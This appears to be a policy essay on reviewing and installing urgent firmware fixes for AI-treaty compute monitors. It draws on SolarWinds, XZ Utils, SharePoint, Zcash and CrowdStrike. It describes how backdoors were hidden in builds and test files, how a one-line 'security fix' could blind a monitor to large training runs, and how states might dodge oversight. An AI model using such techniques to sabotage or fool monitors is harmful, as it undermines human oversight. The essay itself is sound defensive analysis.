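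Arbitrum has a compromise between normal operation and a full shutdown that might also work for treaty monitoring. The emergency action of October 2026 added a guard to the process that settles transactions on Ethereum. Anyone can trigger the guard if that process ever accepts two contradictory answers. The network then keeps running, but withdrawals that aren't yet final have to wait. The equivalent for a data centre would be to let the chips keep running but hold the results inside, with inspectors confirming that nobody had reconnected the outside links. The inspected state would lose less than in a full shutdown, though it could still use a forbidden model within the building.

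States would also have to limit repeated pauses. Engineers can save a model's progress during training and resume later, so they could split a forbidden 30-day run across six five-day pauses. A treaty could cap each site's unwatched days per year and require the chips to stop once a site reached the cap. The inspected state would then have a reason to let the inspectors in quickly.

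## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: harmful changes delivered in trusted updates

States that can replace a monitor's code must be able to recognize a harmful replacement. In two attacks on widely used software, nobody noticed the harmful code before release, and users installed it as part of an official update. The attackers altered SolarWinds' product during compilation, while a contributor whom the maintainer trusted added the harmful code to XZ Utils.

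### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their computer networks. In *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed an attack on the company. The intruders had entered its systems by January 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

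The attackers appear to have tested their method on the October 2019 version of Orion, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. From 20 February 2020 they inserted a backdoor, hidden code that lets an intruder in. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, explains in *SUNSPOT* that the attackers' program waited for SolarWinds to start compiling Orion, swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, and then restored the original. Anyone who read the stored source later would not have found the backdoor. SolarWinds signed the altered product and released it as usual.

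Customers could download the altered versions from late March to early June. After installation, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the backdoor, but that the attackers later broke into fewer than 100 of them. A White House official counted nine federal agencies among the victims.

The attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June, but customers kept running the versions they had installed. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* reports that the security firm FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November. According to Krebs on Security (2020), SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and FireEye published its analysis the next day. The attackers had started inserting the backdoor almost ten months earlier.

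SolarWinds may have missed an earlier chance to find the backdoor. The company had investigated suspicious activity at one customer, working with that customer and two outside security firms, but none of them found the cause. In hindsight, SolarWinds thinks the activity may have been related to the backdoor.

### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), but it had only one main maintainer. Participants at an industry meeting on software security recalled that the attacker won his trust by contributing harmless improvements (*S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025).

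*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) traces how the XZ Utils attack developed. In May and June 2022, the project received messages pressing for more maintainers. The attacker came to do most of the project's work and submitted the first harmful change on 22 January 2024. Version 5.6.0, which contained the backdoor, came out on 24 February. Only eight of the project's recorded changes contained harmful code, and most of the others looked like normal development.

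Most of the backdoor was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files. The part that activated it was only in the source packages that the project released. Someone who looked through the repository would therefore have seen nothing wrong, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

Bugs in the backdoor caused crashes and triggered errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. On 9 March the project released version 5.6.1, which included changes that the attacker had written and publicly discussed as fixes for these errors. Users who installed it to get rid of the errors received a working backdoor that was better hidden.

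Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logging in to a test computer took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and first told Debian's security team, because he thought the problem was in Debian's copy. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March. The next day, 34 days after the first harmful release, Freund (2024) published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. It might have reached far more computers if it had gone unnoticed for a few more weeks or slowed logins less.

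### Which checks could have caught the changes

Signatures would not have protected against either attack. SolarWinds itself signed the altered product. The XZ attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in the email discussion of Freund's findings.

| Check | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor signature | Would not have caught it. The vendor signed the altered product. | Would not have caught it. The attacker had the key. |
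| Several signatures without review | Would not have caught it. Everyone would have signed the same altered file. | Would not have caught it, for the same reason. |
| Comparison of independently built copies | Would have caught it, if the other builders used the stored source and clean computers. | Might have caught it, if one builder used the repository and another used the release package. |
| Source review by rival states | Would not have caught it. The stored source was clean. | Might have caught it, if reviewers also examined the test files and the release package. |
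| Testing | Might have caught it, if the test ran for more than two weeks and someone watched the network traffic. | Might have caught it. Slow logins and memory errors gave it away in practice. |

Testing is the hardest check to judge because its success depends on what the testers happen to examine. Two security firms missed the SolarWinds backdoor when they investigated suspicious activity at a customer. A developer discovered the XZ backdoor by accident.

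Comparing builds can catch changes an attacker makes during compilation, which source review would miss. States still need to review the source, because if it is harmful, they can all compile it correctly and get matching copies.

A treaty could require each approver to compile the reviewed source itself and sign only the hash of its own result. If an attacker broke into state A's build computer and altered the firmware built there, A's hash would differ from everyone else's, so its signature wouldn't count towards the file that the other six had signed. The monitor needs no new feature for this, because it already checks every signature against one hash. But the states must first make the firmware reproducible, and they should use different compilers where they can, since a shared compiler could insert the same backdoor into every state's copy.

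The XZ attack also suggests a broad definition of "source". The approvers should review everything that goes into the build, including test data and build instructions. Each should start from the repository instead of a package someone else prepared. Any file reviewers can't read or regenerate should be grounds for rejection.

### Small fixes, and what a single line can do

These checks are more practical when an urgent fix is small and does only one thing. Reviewers can check whether the repair needs each changed line, and reject the patch if they find any that it doesn't need. In a new version with 40 features, almost any line could belong to one of them. Compound's faulty Proposal 62, for example, mixed a new feature with bug fixes.

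The number of lines in a code change is a poor guide to the harm it can do, as two missing characters in Compound's code showed. A similarly small error could cause a treaty monitor to fail.

Suppose a monitor crashes when it receives a message of more than 1,000 characters, and an attacker can use the crash to take control of it. A one-line patch fixes the flaw by discarding any longer message. But if each cluster's regular status message contains two characters per chip, the patched monitor will also discard the status messages of every cluster with more than 500 chips, and will no longer detect the largest training runs.

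The state that wrote the line could truthfully describe it as a security fix. The line would look the same whether the state made an honest mistake or chose the limit for its side effect. A label such as "security only" reflects what the state wants reviewers to believe about the patch, so they still have to check what it does.

To see the problem, a reviewer would need to know how long genuine messages can be, and that information is elsewhere in the firmware. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), which tests an AI system for reviewing code changes, notes that the decisive evidence can be in code that the change doesn't touch. Reviewers who see only the changed line will tend to approve it. A standing team that already knows the rest of the firmware has a much better chance of catching the problem within a few days.

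Besides a label, the approvers can ask the author for a test that the old firmware fails and the new firmware passes, which would show that the patch repairs the flaw. Reviewers could look for side effects by feeding the same month of recorded messages to both versions and comparing the reports. In the example, a 600-chip cluster would appear in only one set of reports. The comparison wouldn't expose a change that stays dormant during tests, so somebody still has to read the code.

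A hostile state could also plant a flaw in a routine update, report it a year later and offer to write the urgent fix. Engineers from a state that neither wrote the faulty code nor reported the flaw would be a safer choice, but they would probably take longer because they know the code less well. Letting the original engineers write the fix would be safer if a rival's team attacked it first, as suggested earlier.

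### Rivals as reviewers

Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software, and most have little time to check a colleague's work for sabotage. The XZ maintainer had a strong reason to welcome a capable helper. Governments reviewing a rival's patch, by contrast, would employ specialists and have good reason to suspect the author. A state that exposed a harmful change hidden in a patch would protect itself and embarrass its rival.

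A state has less incentive to report a flaw that it can use itself. Suppose state C writes a patch, and state D's engineers discover that it would let any inspected state hide some of its chips. D could report the flaw, or it could sign the patch and hide some of its own chips. If C had instead planted a backdoor that only C could use, D would gain nothing by staying silent and would probably report it. Review by rival states should therefore work better against a backdoor of this kind than against a flaw that anyone who finds it can use.

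D's silence would carry some risk. Its rivals' monitors would have the same flaw, and the other approvers might find it too. If each of the other six has a 30% chance of finding it independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

D could therefore expect to share the secret with at least one other government. That would deter a state that wants the treaty to work, but one that already plans to cheat may not mind if others do too.

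A treaty could make it riskier to stay silent about a known flaw by requiring all the approvers to submit signed review reports at the same time, before seeing one another's. If four governments describe a flaw and another government's report doesn't mention it, that government looks either careless or dishonest. One omission proves little, but repeated omissions over several years would be stronger evidence.

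The joint technical office could also run exercises with flaws it had planted. Reviewers wouldn't know which flaws were planted, so a state that kept quiet about a useful one might be hiding a flaw the office already knew about. The office should sign exercise files with a key that real monitors reject. A government could still report flaws in exercises and stay silent in a real emergency, when it knows the office has had no time to plant any.

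### What automated reviewers can find

Governments would also use software, including AI systems, to review patches. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that practitioners at an industry meeting in September 2024 saw no reliable automated way to detect malicious changes and relied on human review instead. Tests published in 2026 were more encouraging, but the results depended heavily on what the software had to examine.

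The best results come from Lily, a testing tool that doesn't use an AI model, described in *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026). Lily runs a program's new version on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and monitors the program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that never occurs in the new version's routine tests and that the old version doesn't produce from the same input.

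Kokkonis and colleagues planted backdoors in 13 open-source programs, three of them copied from real attacks, and tested every version 20 times, for ten minutes each time. They ran the same tests on 432 harmless changes and 50 harmless releases. Lily also points to the suspicious lines. In one altered release, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

Lily can detect only behaviour that its inputs trigger, and in a sample of 337 changes, those inputs reached an average of about 32% of the changed lines. A backdoor that requires a secret key, like the one in XZ Utils, might never activate during the test. The XZ attackers had also switched off the project's own automated tests of this kind. The one-line fix that discards long messages would probably pass the test, because the monitor makes no unusual requests to the operating system when it ignores a message.

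The software company Quesma gave AI systems a harder task. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in web servers and other network programs, then gave the AI systems only the machine code and some analysis tools. To pass, a system usually had to locate the backdoor. The backdoors were fairly simple, and a skilled human analyst could have found them without much trouble.

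Claude Opus 4.5 found one of them within five minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 found another, only seven lines long, and recognized that it could run commands on the computer, but dismissed it as probably a normal feature. On clean programs, the models raised false alarms 28% of the time. Treaty reviewers would have the source code as well as the machine code, which should make their task easier, but they would face a government that had tried much harder to hide its change.

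*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested AI source code reviewers on 208 flaws planted in ten open-source projects. The reviewers caught fewer flaws when the harmful change came with a plausible explanation, and far fewer when it was in a large batch of harmless changes.

| Test | What the software examined | Harmful changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokkonis and colleagues, Lily | Single changes | 90% | 0.2% |
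| Kokkonis and colleagues, Lily | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |
| Quesma, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine code | 49% | 17% |
| Quesma, GPT-5.2 Codex | Machine code | 46% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, six AI reviewers | Single changes | 42–79% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, three AI reviewers | A batch with 24 harmless changes | 16–22% | Not reported |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each test used different programs and backdoors. But in both tests that varied the amount of code, small changes were easier to check. Older test set-ups account for part of Lily's lower detection rate for whole releases, so release size doesn't explain the entire difference.

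The AI figures may already be out of date, because companies have released stronger models since GPT-5.4, the newest model in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* AI reviewers have also found flaws that nobody had planted. The system in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* found twelve previously undisclosed flaws in five software projects.

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could detect the XZ backdoor. GPT-5 compared summaries of the differences between a clean version and the altered one, and correctly classified the altered one as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini did not, though both models ranked the harmful functions among the five most suspicious of 79. This is weak evidence of how well the models would detect new attacks, because the XZ case was already famous and GPT-5 may have learned about it in training.

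### Could automated review shorten the window?

The software is fast enough, since all 20 of Lily's ten-minute runs would fit into an afternoon on one computer. It is harder to tell how much risk the tools remove and how often they would delay a genuine fix.

In the earlier example, a patch with a hidden alteration had a 10% chance of getting five of seven signatures. Suppose the states add an AI reviewer that catches 49% of such patches, and that an alarm stops the patch. If all seven use the same AI model, a harmful patch passes only if that model and enough human reviewers miss it, so the chance falls to

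0.51 × 10% ≈ 5%.

If each state instead uses a different AI model, and the models make unrelated mistakes, the chance that a harmful patch gets past all seven falls to about 0.09%. The true figure would be between the two, since companies train their models on much of the same material. States should therefore avoid relying on one model, which might also come from a company in one of the rival states.

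More reviewers also mean more false alarms. If each of seven models independently has a 17% chance of a false alarm on a clean patch, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is 73%. A state that wanted to keep the flaw could then cite its own model's warning as a reason to delay the patch.

A vote among AI systems wouldn't solve this. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to look for errors, unanimously confirmed a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. A treaty could let an AI warning delay an urgent fix only if the state that raises it supplies a test that the other approvers can run. Some warnings about real backdoors would fail that standard, because a backdoor that opens only with a secret key is hard to trigger on demand. Human reviewers should therefore still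 read the flagged lines before they sign.

The states could use the gains from automated review to save time instead of reducing risk. With one shared AI reviewer, each government's chance of catching a hidden alteration could drop from 50% to about 40%, and the overall risk would still be 10%. That would justify a somewhat shorter review window, though none of these tests measured how many days it would save. The states would still need human review, particularly for a one-line fix whose danger depends on how long a genuine message can be.

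## Microsoft's partner programme and Zcash: reviewing a fix reveals the flaw

A government that reads a fix closely enough to rule out a smuggled change also learns where the flaw is. Some of the governments reading it may want to attack a rival's monitors or cheat on their own. The argument that review is itself dangerous goes like this:

1. Approvers must see a fix to judge it.
2. A fix shows a capable reader where the flaw is.
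3. Some approvers can attack devices that don't have the fix yet.
4. So review itself can begin the exposure window.

In the example with seven states, the approvers received the fix on 15 March and the last device started running it on 30 May. If no attacker knew of the flaw before 15 March, the review gave seven governments up to 76 days to exploit it.

Each premise has exceptions. Approvers don't have to read a fix if they let another body judge it, as states do with the IAEA's equipment, but they then depend on that body to catch any change hidden in the fix. They can also approve a temporary measure, such as turning off a feature, without knowing exactly what is wrong with the feature.

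How much a fix reveals about the flaw depends partly on its size. A good engineer can find the flaw almost immediately from a ten-line patch, but the same ten lines are harder to pick out among thousands of unrelated changes. Keeping a fix small makes it easier to review, but it also makes the flaw easier to exploit.

Whether an approver can attack depends on the flaw. Any of the seven states could use a bug that lets an inspected state falsify readings, because all of them are inspected. A government trying to steal secrets from a rival's data centre would also need a way to reach the monitor there.

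The conclusion also assumes that nobody dangerous already knows of the flaw. If an attacker has been using it for months, hiding the fix from the approvers protects very little. If a researcher in state C found it, withholding the fix from the other six governments could leave C as the only government able to exploit it.

### SharePoint, July 2025

Through its Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, Microsoft gives security companies details of flaws before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks when the patches come out. Members sign non-disclosure agreements. Some have received proof-of-concept code, which shows how an attack works.

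In July 2025 attackers broke into organizations that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on their own servers. Satter's Reuters report, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, gives the dates on which Microsoft had told its partners about the SharePoint flaws. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the attacks.

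| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Somebody discovers the flaw. |
| 24 June | Microsoft sends partners the first notice. |
| 3 July | Microsoft sends a second notice. |
| 7 July | Microsoft sends a third notice. The first known attempts to exploit the flaws begin. |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases the first patches. |
| 18 July | One group of attackers starts deploying ransomware. |
| 19 July | Microsoft publishes a warning about active attacks. |
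| By 22 July | Microsoft has released stronger patches for every supported version. |

Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors* reports that the security firm Check Point also saw the first attempts on 7 July, against a major Western government. ProPublica reports that the attackers reached hundreds of companies and government agencies, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed two groups that it says work for the Chinese state and a third that it believes is based in China. The Chinese government denied involvement.

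Those dates show that partners had details of the flaws before the attacks and that the attacks began before the public had a patch, but they don't prove that a partner leaked anything. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about software flaws, thought one had. "A leak happened here somewhere," he told The Register, as quoted on Slashdot. He pointed out that partners get the first notice two weeks before a release, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*.

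The timing is a good reason to investigate a possible leak, but it is far from proof and could be a coincidence. If attackers who had found the flaws independently were equally likely to start on any day in the eight weeks before the patch, there was a one in four chance that they would start during the two-week notice period. A leak from a partner would almost always produce that timing, so the dates raise the odds of a leak, relative to independent discovery, about fourfold.

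A leak could also have come from the engineers who maintained SharePoint. ProPublica found that engineers in China had done this work for years and had recently fixed bugs in the version that attackers targeted, though it was unclear whether any of them had a role in the attacks. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team and that managers reviewed its code. A leak under a treaty would be similarly hard to trace, because suspicion would fall on both the engineers who wrote the fix and the governments that reviewed it.

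Microsoft investigated whether a leak had led to the attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). In August it declined to disclose the investigation's status, and no finding appears to have become public since. Microsoft had already expelled a partner for leaking, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

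The patches of 8 July also failed to close the flaws completely, and attackers bypassed them. An incomplete fix would be especially bad under a treaty because it would show every approver where the flaw was while leaving the monitors open to attack, and the approvers would then have to review a second fix.

### What Microsoft's partners receive now

In July 2025 Microsoft restricted what it sends to firms in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. These firms no longer receive proof-of-concept code. A spokesperson said in August that they would instead get a more general written description at the same time as the patches. The programme's current published rules give them six hours' notice.

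| Partner | Notice before the monthly patches |
|---|---|
| Firms under mandatory disclosure laws, and new members | 6 hours |
| Firms with a good record and no such obligation | 24 hours |
| Experienced firms that share data on threats | 5 days |

A fourth, invitation-only group helps Microsoft test its guidance. Outside that group, even the most trusted partners now get five days instead of the two weeks Childs described.

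Microsoft can tell a partner less because the partner doesn't have to approve anything. With six hours' notice and a general description, a security firm can still prepare some protection for its customers, but a government couldn't responsibly sign a firmware update. Microsoft can also expel a firm and continue the programme, while a treaty that expelled a major power for leaking a flaw would probably lose its ability to monitor that power.

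### Zcash, 2018: a fix that nobody announced

The developers of Zcash kept a flaw secret by also concealing the fix. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that lets people hide the details of a payment. The sender supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the network check that the payment follows the rules without seeing those details. On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the firm that developed Zcash, found a flaw in those proofs (Electric Coin Company, 2019).

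The flaw let an attacker produce a convincing proof for a false payment, and so create coins undetected. The attacker needed information from a large file recording the procedure that had generated Zcash's original settings. The company had put this file online soon after Zcash launched in 2016. It now took the file down and pretended to have deleted it by accident.

Four people at the company knew about the flaw. Gabizon proposed an emergency upgrade to replace the faulty settings. His colleague Sean Bowe suggested hiding the fix in Sapling, an upgrade already planned for later that year, which would bring in a new proof system anyway. They chose Bowe's plan. Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018, 241 days after Gabizon's discovery, and the company waited another 100 days before telling the public on 5 February 2019.

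Secrecy probably protected Zcash's users. Very few people had downloaded the file, and experts had missed the flaw for years. An emergency upgrade would have revealed that something was wrong with the settings and prompted people to look for it. The company found no evidence of counterfeiting, but its main check, whether more coins had left the hidden part of the system than had gone in, would have missed a smaller amount.

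Other cryptocurrencies had copied the faulty system. On 13 November the company told two of them, Horizen and Komodo, to switch to the new proof system, without saying what was wrong with the old one. Horizen asked to see the details before they became public, and the company refused. Both projects appear to have followed its advice anyway. They had exchanged or were arranging disclosure agreements with the company, and had no particular reason to think it wanted to harm them.

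### Why rival states couldn't accept a concealed fix

A treaty approver would have good reason to be suspicious of an update like Sapling. Its developers knew something important about the new code that its reviewers didn't, and they had told a false story to hide it. Someone smuggling in a harmful change would do the same. The approvers could look for harmful code, but they couldn't rely on the developers' explanation for each change.

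Allowing concealed fixes would also give an excuse to a state that hid malicious code in an update. If state D found an unexplained change in an update written by state C, C could claim that it was quietly fixing a flaw and that D had endangered everyone by asking about it. D would struggle to disprove this without seeing the supposed flaw.

The four insiders who kept the Zcash flaw secret wanted the currency to succeed, but four engineers working for state C might tell their government about a flaw in the monitors. It would then have 241 days to exploit that flaw in its rivals' monitors or its own.

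States could reduce the risk with a sealed explanation. The patch's developers would write down what the flaw was and which lines repaired it, then give every approver a hash of that document along with the update. After installation they would release the document, and the approvers would check it against the hash and test the old firmware to confirm that the flaw was real. This would stop C from inventing an excuse after D had caught it. But the approvers would still have signed without knowing what they were signing, so a sealed explanation is better for settling disputes than for preventing harm.

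### Zcash, 2026: turning the feature off first

Eight years later, Zcash's developers handled another serious flaw differently. It was in Orchard, the newest part of the system for hidden payments, and could have let someone spend the same coins more than once. BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, reports that several audits had missed it since Orchard's launch in May 2022. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, a post on the Zcash community's forum, gives the timeline.

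Taylor Hornby, an independent researcher, reported the flaw late on 29 May 2026, and engineers confirmed it within hours. A direct patch would have let anyone with the updated code learn too much about the flaw, so they first released an update that stopped all Orchard transactions. It took effect around midnight on 1 June, about three days after Hornby's report and two hours late because the first attempt had failed. The full repair followed about 24 hours later, and the public learned the details on 4 June.

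People could tell from the temporary update that Orchard had a problem, but not what the problem was, and by the time the real fix appeared, attackers had nothing left to exploit. But the update also stopped users from moving their Orchard funds for a day, and some complained on the forum that their wallets still couldn't send payments after the repair because the software hadn't caught up.

This is a better model for rival states than the concealed fix of 2018. If an update only turns off a feature, an approver has to check that it does that and nothing else, which doesn't require understanding the flaw. The approvers can study the full repair once the flawed code is no longer running.

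Zcash's miners and exchanges shared an interest in acting quickly but still needed private contact over a weekend to coordinate. Treaty states would need to arrange such contacts, the switch and any substitute monitoring beforehand.

### Fixes released months before disclosure

Developers of free software often publish a fix without explaining it and disclose the flaw months later, when most users have upgraded. Developers of the Lightning Network, a payment system built on Bitcoin, follow this practice. Kumar (2026), in *Who Patches the Lightning Network?*, used the features that the network's computers announced to one another to work out which releases they were running. For the flaws that Kumar could track in the two main programs, the first fixed release came out a median of 256 days before disclosure.

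Delaying disclosure does reduce the number of vulnerable computers. Half of the computers running LND, the most widely used program, upgraded within 88 days of a release. When developers disclosed one LND flaw 69 days after its fix, 51% of LND computers were still on an affected release. When they disclosed a group of flaws on 11 August 2026, 446 days after the fix, 15% were.

But the remaining operators mostly ignored the disclosure. Two months later, 71% of the LND computers exposed on 11 August were still running an affected release. Only 10% had upgraded, and the rest had gone offline. Only one of the 12 disclosures that Kumar could test clearly sped up upgrades, and it came from the developers of a rival program called Core Lightning.

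Kumar measured upgrades, not attacks, so the study can't show whether anyone worked out a flaw from an unexplained fix during those months. The code was public throughout, and the developers relied on nobody recognizing what a change was for. By October, Core Lightning's developers were reporting attacks on unpatched computers.

A long embargo is less useful under a treaty, because the approving states have already seen the fix. It would mainly hide the flaw from outsiders while technicians updated the last monitors. The states could therefore end the embargo and publish the details once every monitor had attested that it was running the new version. They would also need a final deadline, because an inspected state could otherwise keep the flaw secret indefinitely by leaving one monitor unpatched.

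### How quickly a fix becomes an attack

The danger of review depends on how long a capable reader needs to turn a fix into a working attack. If that takes longer than approving and installing the fix, the flaw will be closed before the attack is ready. The table compares the 76 days in the earlier example with a ten-day emergency process.

| Time needed to build an attack | Exposure if approval and installation take 76 days | Exposure if they take 10 days |
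|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 56 days | None |
| 5 days | 71 days | 5 days |
| 1 day | 75 days | 9 days |

If attackers speed up from 20 days to one, they gain 19 days under the slow process, which already gave them plenty of time. Under the fast process, a review that was safe now leaves devices exposed for nine days. Faster attackers therefore remove much of the benefit of a faster emergency procedure, unless states protect the devices before sharing the fix.

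The SharePoint attacks give a rough idea of how quickly attackers could exploit a disclosed flaw in 2025. If a partner leaked the first notice, attackers started using it within 13 days. They also had a way around the 8 July patches within two weeks. Both periods may include time when the attackers weren't working on the flaws, and they may have known about the flaws before the first notice.

AI has probably shortened these times since then. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) warns that attackers can find and combine flaws faster than manual methods allow, but the warning is general, includes no measurement, and comes from a company that sells security products. The Orchard case is more concrete. Hornby found the flaw during an AI-assisted review, one day after the release of a new generation of AI tools. Several audits over four years had missed it.

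Hornby had to find an unknown flaw in a large system. A treaty approver would have an easier task, because the fix would show which lines of code to examine. The tools that help reviewers find a suspicious change in an update should also help an attacker identify a security repair. This evidence doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many days an AI system would need to turn a patch into an attack on a treaty monitor. States could measure that time on their own firmware by giving a test team an old fix that is already installed and timing how long the team takes to break an unpatched device.

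Until they have such a measurement, they should assume that an approver could attack within a day of receiving a fix. This may be too pessimistic for sealed hardware that an attacker has to reach in person. But planning for 20 days when the real figure is one would leave the firmware open to attack during every emergency review.

### Laws that require companies to report flaws

An embargo among the approvers may also conflict with national law. Since 2021 China has required companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, which is why Microsoft restricted its partners there. A Chinese company that built part of a treaty monitor and found a flaw in it might therefore have to tell Beijing before the other approvers knew.

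The European Union introduced a narrower duty on 11 September 2026. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of digital products sold in the EU must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out three deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of the maker becoming aware of the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
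- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

The maker sends each report to one national response team, which passes it on to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally receives it at the same time as the first team. In exceptional circumstances, the first team can delay sharing the report on security grounds. ENISA may then see only partial information at first, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

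The EU law doesn't require anyone to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, so the researcher's discovery on 1 March in the earlier example wouldn't have triggered the reporting requirement. But if engineers later found evidence of an attack, several European governments, including some that weren't approvers, might have to be told about the flaw within days.

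It isn't clear that a treaty monitor would count as a product on the EU market, and the treaty should settle the question. The states could exempt monitoring firmware from their reporting laws, but a rival would struggle to confirm that a government had stopped collecting the reports. A more dependable rule would require any report to one government to go to all the approvers at the same time. No government would then get a private head start, but more governments would know about a flaw before anyone had fixed it.

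### Sending the fix to every approver at once

Releasing a fix to all seven approvers at the same time is the easiest remedy to agree on, because it treats them equally. No government would have days to use the file before its rivals received it, and none could accuse another of having had an early copy.

It does nothing to reduce the number of readers. Suppose each government that receives a fix has a 10% chance of using it for an attack or letting it leak. With seven independent governments, the chance that at least one does so is

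1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52, or 52%.

Sending the fix to only five would lower the chance to 41%. But if five signatures are required, any one of the five could block the fix, and two states would have to run firmware they had never examined.

Simultaneous release also doesn't remove the head start of whoever found the flaw or wrote the fix. In the example, the researcher's own government might have known about the flaw since 1 March, two weeks before the other states. The states could shorten this period by letting the joint technical office write urgent fixes, with engineers from rival governments working together from the start. Hiding a head start would then require people who report to different governments to cooperate or be careless.

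### Reviewing the fix in a supervised room

The approvers could instead send their reviewers to a guarded room with no phones or outside connections. The reviewers would read the source and compile it on computers in the room. They would leave with only their recommendation and the file's hash, which is all a government needs to sign the update.

The room's weakness is that a reviewer who has spent a day on a ten-line fix will remember it and could explain the flaw to colleagues that evening. The room works better for a large update, which nobody can memorize, but an emergency patch should be small. Keeping the reviewers inside until technicians have fixed the monitors would solve the problem if installation took a day or two, but it isn't realistic if installation takes six weeks.

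The room would also make the review worse. Governments couldn't bring in their own laboratory equipment, compilers or AI models unless the others agreed, and each would distrust equipment supplied by a rival. Travel could use up several days of a short review period. The states could avoid some of these problems by keeping a permanent room at the technical office, where the standing reviewers already worked and each government had installed its tools in advance.

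A supervised room protects the fix during review but not necessarily during installation, because the finished file has to leave the room to be installed. An inspected state with custody of a monitor could try to copy the file on delivery and compare it with the old version. Encryption would help if only the device could decrypt the file, but the original flaw might have exposed the device's keys.

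### Protecting the devices before showing the fix

The strongest remedy is to take protective measures before disclosure, because they limit the harm even if a leak occurs. When no complete SharePoint fix was available, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organizations that couldn't turn on a particular defence to disconnect their public-facing servers from the internet (*Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities*, 2025). The treaty equivalent would be to turn off the faulty feature, cut an outside connection or bring in substitute monitoring before sending the approvers the code.

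The protective measure should reveal as little as possible about the flaw. Microsoft's advance notices were also meant to protect customers, but they may have helped the attackers. If remote maintenance is turned off, an approver learns only that there is probably a bug somewhere in that feature, which could be thousands of lines of code. An instruction to reject status messages longer than 1,000 characters practically reveals the bug. When states have a choice, they should use the broader measure first, even though it disables more than the flaw requires.

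The inspected state can undermine this by refusing to turn the feature off or only pretending to. The other states would therefore need attestation, or somebody on site, to confirm that it is off. The technical office would also need a deadline, because waiting for all seven states to comply before releasing the fix would let any one of them delay the review. A few days seems sensible. After that, the office should release the fix to everyone, and the approvers should stop relying on readings from any monitor still unprotected.

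## CrowdStrike and Georgia's voting machines: installing a fix too fast or too slowly

After the approvers sign a fix, someone has to install it on every monitor. In the earlier seven-state example, installation took 45 of the 90 days of exposure. Sending the fix to every monitor at once could save most of that time, but a mistake in the fix could disable them all together. A treaty could instead let each state choose its own installation date, as American states do with voting machines, but the flaw might stay unpatched for years.

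### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The security firm CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. It runs deep inside Windows and starts early so that it can catch malicious software that does the same. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the two channels through which the company updated Falcon in July 2024. New program code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files describing what Falcon should look for, which CrowdStrike classed as settings, went to all customers at once.

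At 04:09 UTC on 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a settings file, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those devices ran critical services. The file was a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so CrowdStrike could easily have released it more slowly.

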